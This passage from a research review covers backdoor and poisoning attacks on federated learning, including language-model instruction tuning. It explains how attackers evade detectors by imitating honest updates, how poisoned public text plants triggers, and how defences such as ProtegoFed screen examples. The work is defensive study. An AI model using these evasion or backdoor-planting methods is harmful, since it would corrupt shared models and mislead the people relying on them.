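Honest clients also have most of their update's length in other directions, but those parts largely cancel when the server averages them. Suppose seven honest clients and three attackers all have a similarity of 0.6. If the honest clients' remaining parts are unrelated, they add a combined length of about 0.21 to the average, spread over millions of directions. The attackers can all choose the same direction and add 0.24 in it.

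The more the updates from honest clients differ, the wider the range of updates the server has to accept. An attacker can hide in this variation more easily when more of it lies in the direction of the attack. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) derives a ratio that measures the share of the variation in that direction.

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) tested FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates differ from a prediction based on their past updates. On two simple image datasets, it caught every attacker without flagging any honest client. It missed every attacker on a dataset of handwriting from many writers, where clients' updates lay further apart. They then simulated attackers who knew the rule and kept their deviations within the range it tolerated. FLDetector missed attackers in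 all but one of the combinations of dataset, training method and share of malicious clients, and often removed honest clients instead.

A server cannot simply define the accepted set to exclude every backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* proves that ruling out backdoors is at least as hard as ruling out adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model err.

### What imitation costs the attacker

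Defenders often reply that an update can't do much harm while resembling those from honest clients. *TinyGuard* (2026) tested this for a defence that compares summary statistics of each update, such as how many of its values are close to zero. The simulated attacker knew the rule and searched for updates that pointed in a harmful direction but had statistics similar to those of honest clients' updates. Updates that matched closely had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to the harmful direction. To get above 0.3, the attacker had to send updates whose statistics were clearly abnormal.

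The paper calls a cosine similarity of 0.07 comparable to random noise, but whether it is depends on the size of the model. Two random directions in a million dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.001. An update also has far more parameters than the defence has statistics, so a better search might have found a more harmful update.

When an attacker tries to make the model worse at everything, honest clients' updates counteract the attack in every round, and imitating those updates to avoid detection can greatly reduce the damage. How much damage the attack does depends heavily on the task. Khan and colleagues found that with 20% of clients malicious, an attack designed for the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on easy images of digits and by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. When they trained a small language model on posts by about 342,000 Stack Overflow users,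 with fewer than 2% of the clients malicious, their attack had no effect even on a plain average. An inconspicuous attack can do serious damage where honest clients differ more, as in Malkani's hospital experiments.

Imitating honest clients should hinder a backdoor attacker less. If no honest data contain the trigger, small contributions can add up over many rounds. An attacker with an alignment of 0.07 would then move the model as far in 100 rounds as a perfectly aligned attacker would in seven.

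Tusar and Sazid conclude from their tests on network records that looking honest conflicts with planting a backdoor. Against their defence, RepGuard, the backdoor succeeded 39% of the time when attackers imitated honest internal features and 40% when they did not. But if imitation weakened the backdoor, it should also have done so under FedAvg, which has no defence. There, success fell only from 84% to 79%, and results varied by more than 25 points between runs. In this experiment, imitation seems to have weakened the backdoor very little, if at all, and not to have helped the attackers.

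In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that a backdoor can make a model less useful. They repeated six published backdoor attacks under conditions they consider realistic. Between 1% and 10% of 100 clients were malicious, the server drew ten clients at random per round, and clients differed in their data, computing power and connections. On tabular data, several attacks mostly failed, and one succeeded only at a setting where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed. But on two text-classification datasets, several attacks still worked well, and the strongest reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. The server used plain FedAvg, so the results show how much a backdoor reduces the model's usefulness, not what an attacker loses by evading a trust score.

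Chen, Zhao and colleagues also argue that random selection makes a sustained attack almost impossible. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients each round, the chance of drawing a particular client five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. But an attacker who controls ten of those clients would have at least one selected in 67% of rounds, and in five successive rounds 13% of the time. A backdoor may not need successive rounds. In a federation of ten hospitals, the server would normally use every client in every round.

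For language models, it is mostly unknown how much attackers weaken a backdoor by imitating honest clients. Chen and colleagues' FedGraph paper did not measure how much of the backdoor would have survived if the attackers had tried to look honest.

### Poisoned text among honest clients

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, February 2026) studies federations in which every client is honest. An attacker outside the federation puts poisoned examples into public datasets, crowdsourced collections or chatbot conversations, and the clients unknowingly train on them.

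In the main experiments, ten clients with IID data fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer questions. The trigger was either an ordinary adverb or a meaningless string of letters. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor succeeded between 93% and 99.5% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of over 85% with just under 10% poisoned.) With only 2% poisoned, it still succeeded more than 70% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

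The backdoor's success also depended on how many clients held poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it worked less than 1% of the time when one client in ten was affected and more than 60% of the time when four in ten were. If the rate refers to each affected client's own data, as it does in the team's later work, then 4% of all the data was poisoned in the four-client case. Spreading half that amount evenly across all clients did more damage.

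Zhao, Hu and Liu explain this by treating the backdoor as a weak signal that many clients send at once. They write an affected client's update as

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{backdoor}} + \epsilon_k,$$

where $\lambda$ is the backdoor's share and $\epsilon_k$ is noise. The backdoor parts point in nearly the same direction, so they add up, while the noise partly cancels. Suppose each of ten updates has a backdoor part of length 0.1 and unrelated noise of length 1. In the average, the backdoor part still has length 0.1, but the noise has shrunk to 0.32. The backdoor is therefore easier to see in the combined update than in any client's.

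To measure the signal, they compare the average update of affected clients with that of clean ones and call the difference the backdoor direction, $v$. If $\Delta_v$ is the part of the global update $\Delta$ that lies along $v$, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_v \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \Delta_v \rVert^2}.$$

A server could not use this ratio as a defence because computing it requires knowing which clients were affected. The ratio is also a poor measure of danger, since it peaks when half the clients are affected and then falls even though the backdoor keeps getting stronger. It falls because fewer clean clients remain for comparison.

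The ratio also rises quickly during training, then declines as the model learns the backdoor and the poisoned examples stop producing large gradients. From then on, the affected clients' updates look much like those of other clients. If a reputation score gives less weight to older evidence, these clients' scores would gradually recover while the backdoor remained in the model.

Existing defences had mixed results against this threat, although the paper's abstract calls them "fundamentally ineffective". Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. Above that, they failed, as would any rule that relies on a clean majority. With the third defence, FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule, the success rate rose even when only a minority of clients were affected. FreqFed did much worse in the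 FedGraph tests, where a minority of malicious clients had half their data poisoned and the honest clients' data were non-IID.

If all clients have the same share of poisoned data, comparing them with each other cannot help detect it. FLTrust's root dataset would not help much either, because FLTrust can only shift weight from some clients to others.

### Screening examples instead of clients

*ProtegoFed* (2026), from the same research group, looks for poisoned examples on the clients' own machines. The method relies on poisoned examples producing unusually similar gradients. This happens because a typical backdoor links many questions to one output, while clean examples pair many questions with many answers.

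The screening takes place once, before training:

1. Each client calculates the gradient of every training example for one LoRA matrix in the model's last layer. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which FreqFed uses on whole updates, and clusters the results. It then sends the server the average of its largest cluster.
2. The server clusters these averages and takes the centre of the largest group as a reference for clean data.
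3. Each client adds the reference to its own examples and clusters them again. It keeps only the examples that end up in the same cluster as the reference.

The reference matters most for clients whose data is mostly poisoned. Without it, a clinic with 70% of its examples poisoned would keep its largest cluster, which is the poisoned one, and discard its clean data. In a test where 60% of clients had mostly poisoned data, with poison from two attackers, the method found 99% of poisoned examples with the reference and 11% without it.

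In the main tests, 25 clients with IID data each had 10% of their examples poisoned. Across four question-answering datasets and four types of trigger, ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in all 16 cases. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in 12 cases with Krum and in 13 with FreqFed. When no examples were poisoned, ProtegoFed's screening lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. The screening also worked on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time.

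The choice of layer made a large difference. On one dataset, the method found all the poisoned examples using the last layer's $B$ matrix but only 28% using the first layer's. This is further reason to doubt Safe-FedLLM's choice to use only the first layer, although Safe-FedLLM examines whole updates from a different kind of attack.

The method can discard a lot of clean data. In the hardest of the settings labeled non-IID, it found 98% of the poison in one dataset, but its F1 score of 68% implies that nearly half of what it removed was clean. Those settings mainly varied how much poison each client had, rather than the language or subject of its data. If the server's reference came from Spanish notes, the Basque clinic might keep its few Spanish examples and discard the rest.

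In all the main tests, the poisoned examples also trained the model to add the same sentence with a malicious link. In the one adaptive test, which used a trigger with four different outputs, the method found only 62% of the poisoned examples, a smaller share than before. However, this backdoor worked only 0.75% of the time even without a defence, so it was hardly a threat. Poisoned medical data that taught many different wrong answers might be harder to find and more effective.

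Screening relies on clients to remove their own poisoned examples, so it cannot replace a defence against malicious clients. When 40% of clients were malicious and sent misleading averages, honest clients still found over 99% of their poisoned examples. The malicious clients trained on theirs anyway, and the backdoor succeeded 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed on the server reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero.

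The averages could also reveal something about a client's data, because an average over very few examples may come close to one of them.

### When there is nobody to exclude

Trust scores rely on two assumptions, that poison comes from particular clients and that excluding those clients improves the model. The second can fail even when the first holds. Suppose four of ten clinics have unknowingly downloaded a bad dataset, and a tenth of the examples at each of those four are poisoned. Excluding the four would remove the poisoned 4% of the federation's data, but also 36% that is good.

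This is partly an old problem. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) already listed faulty preprocessing and wrong labels alongside deliberate attacks. Poison spread across clients is different because someone outside the federation can plant it deliberately without any client intending harm. A federation might do better to record where training text came from, so that if several clinics report similar suspicious examples, it can trace them to a common source.

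The poison may even be in the model before the federation starts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) trained models from scratch on partly poisoned public text and found that the backdoor survived fine-tuning on clean data for command-line tasks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), reports that poisoning 0.1% of the text gave a 92.7% success rate on the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a single attempt would succeed only about 8% of the time.

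The experiment did not involve federated training. But if a server sent such a model to clients, the finished model could contain a backdoor even if every client were honest and all their data were clean. Scoring the clients' updates would not identify the source of the backdoor.

### What a fair test requires

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 defences against poisoning and found that most evaluations made the defence look better than it was. About 40% of the papers used only simple attacks, such as swapped labels or random noise, and about half used IID data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, argue that experiments exaggerate the danger by giving attackers too many clients and letting them take part whenever they like. Both criticisms can be right, since an experiment can include too many attackers and make their attacks too simple.

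Tests should include an attacker who knows the defence's rule and tries to do as much harm as possible using only updates that the rule accepts. Testers should also report how well this adapted attack works without a defence, as ProtegoFed does. Otherwise, readers may credit the defence when the attack was simply weak. Failing to find a harmful update that the rule accepts does not show that none exists, but the result is stronger evidence if the testers tried several search methods.

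An evaluation should describe how its clients' data differ, not just call the data non-IID. Khan and colleagues compared two common ways of dividing clothing images among clients. At the most uneven setting of each, an attack reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy from 84% to 75% in the first division and from 86% to 59% in the second. In the first division, groups of clients had nearly identical mixtures of images, which made malicious updates easier to notice. For language models, a realistic test should include clients that differ in language, subject and style.

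If researchers choose a threshold after seeing which clients are malicious, the test measures how well malicious and honest clients could be separated, not how well the server would have separated them. The same applies if they choose the assumed number of attackers this way. Lelle's test for backdoored adapters is a good example of fixing the threshold in advance, because he set it on one model and then used it on two others.

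*Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that even defences that need no information about the attack may rely on hidden assumptions about the attacker's tactics. To check for this, developers could hold back some kinds of attack and test the defence on them only after its design is final. For a defence meant to protect language models, the held-back attacks should include a different goal as well as a different trigger. For example, if the attacks used during development make the model refuse requests, a held-back attack could make it give bad advice.

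A rise in accuracy does not show that a score found the attackers, since Palit's system improved accuracy while its detection was close to guessing. Papers should therefore report how many attackers and honest clients the server excluded, including in runs without an attack. Li and colleagues tested FedLNS with no malicious clients. On their GPT-style model with IID data, FedLNS had a perplexity of 1,247, almost the same as FedAvg's 1,243, but this does not show how many clients it excluded.

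The table shows what six defences for language models were tested on.

| Defence | Attacker who knew the rule | Differences between honest clients | False exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGraph | No | Mainly text length | Reported |
| Safe-FedLLM | No | One honest dataset per run | Reported |
| FedLNS | No | Uneven split of training text | Not reported |
| CHORUS | One run, against one of its two tests | Non-IID instructions | Reported |
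| IndexGuard | Yes, using false lists | Proportions of news categories | Combined with missed attackers |
| ProtegoFed | One type of backdoor | Mainly the share of poison | Examples, not clients |

FedGraph was tested against the widest range of attack goals, including refusals, negative sentiment and harmful answers. Tao and colleagues fixed Safe-FedLLM's classifier in advance, and ProtegoFed used the same clustering thresholds throughout. None of the six defenses passed a test that combined an adaptive attacker, honest clients that differed greatly from one another, and an unfamiliar attack goal.

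Results should also come from several runs. After three runs, Tusar and Sazid's method appeared to have a large and significant advantage on one dataset, but after six the advantage was no longer significant. Comparing papers is even harder because their experiments differ in many ways, so Dao and colleagues built a standard benchmark. Chen, Zhao and colleagues recommend averaging a backdoor's success over the last 10% of rounds and reporting how much it fluctuates, because a single round can be misleading.

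If most of a server's false exclusions fall on the Basque clinic, an average over all clients won't show it. Khan and colleagues found that only 4% of the papers they reviewed reported results for individual clients.
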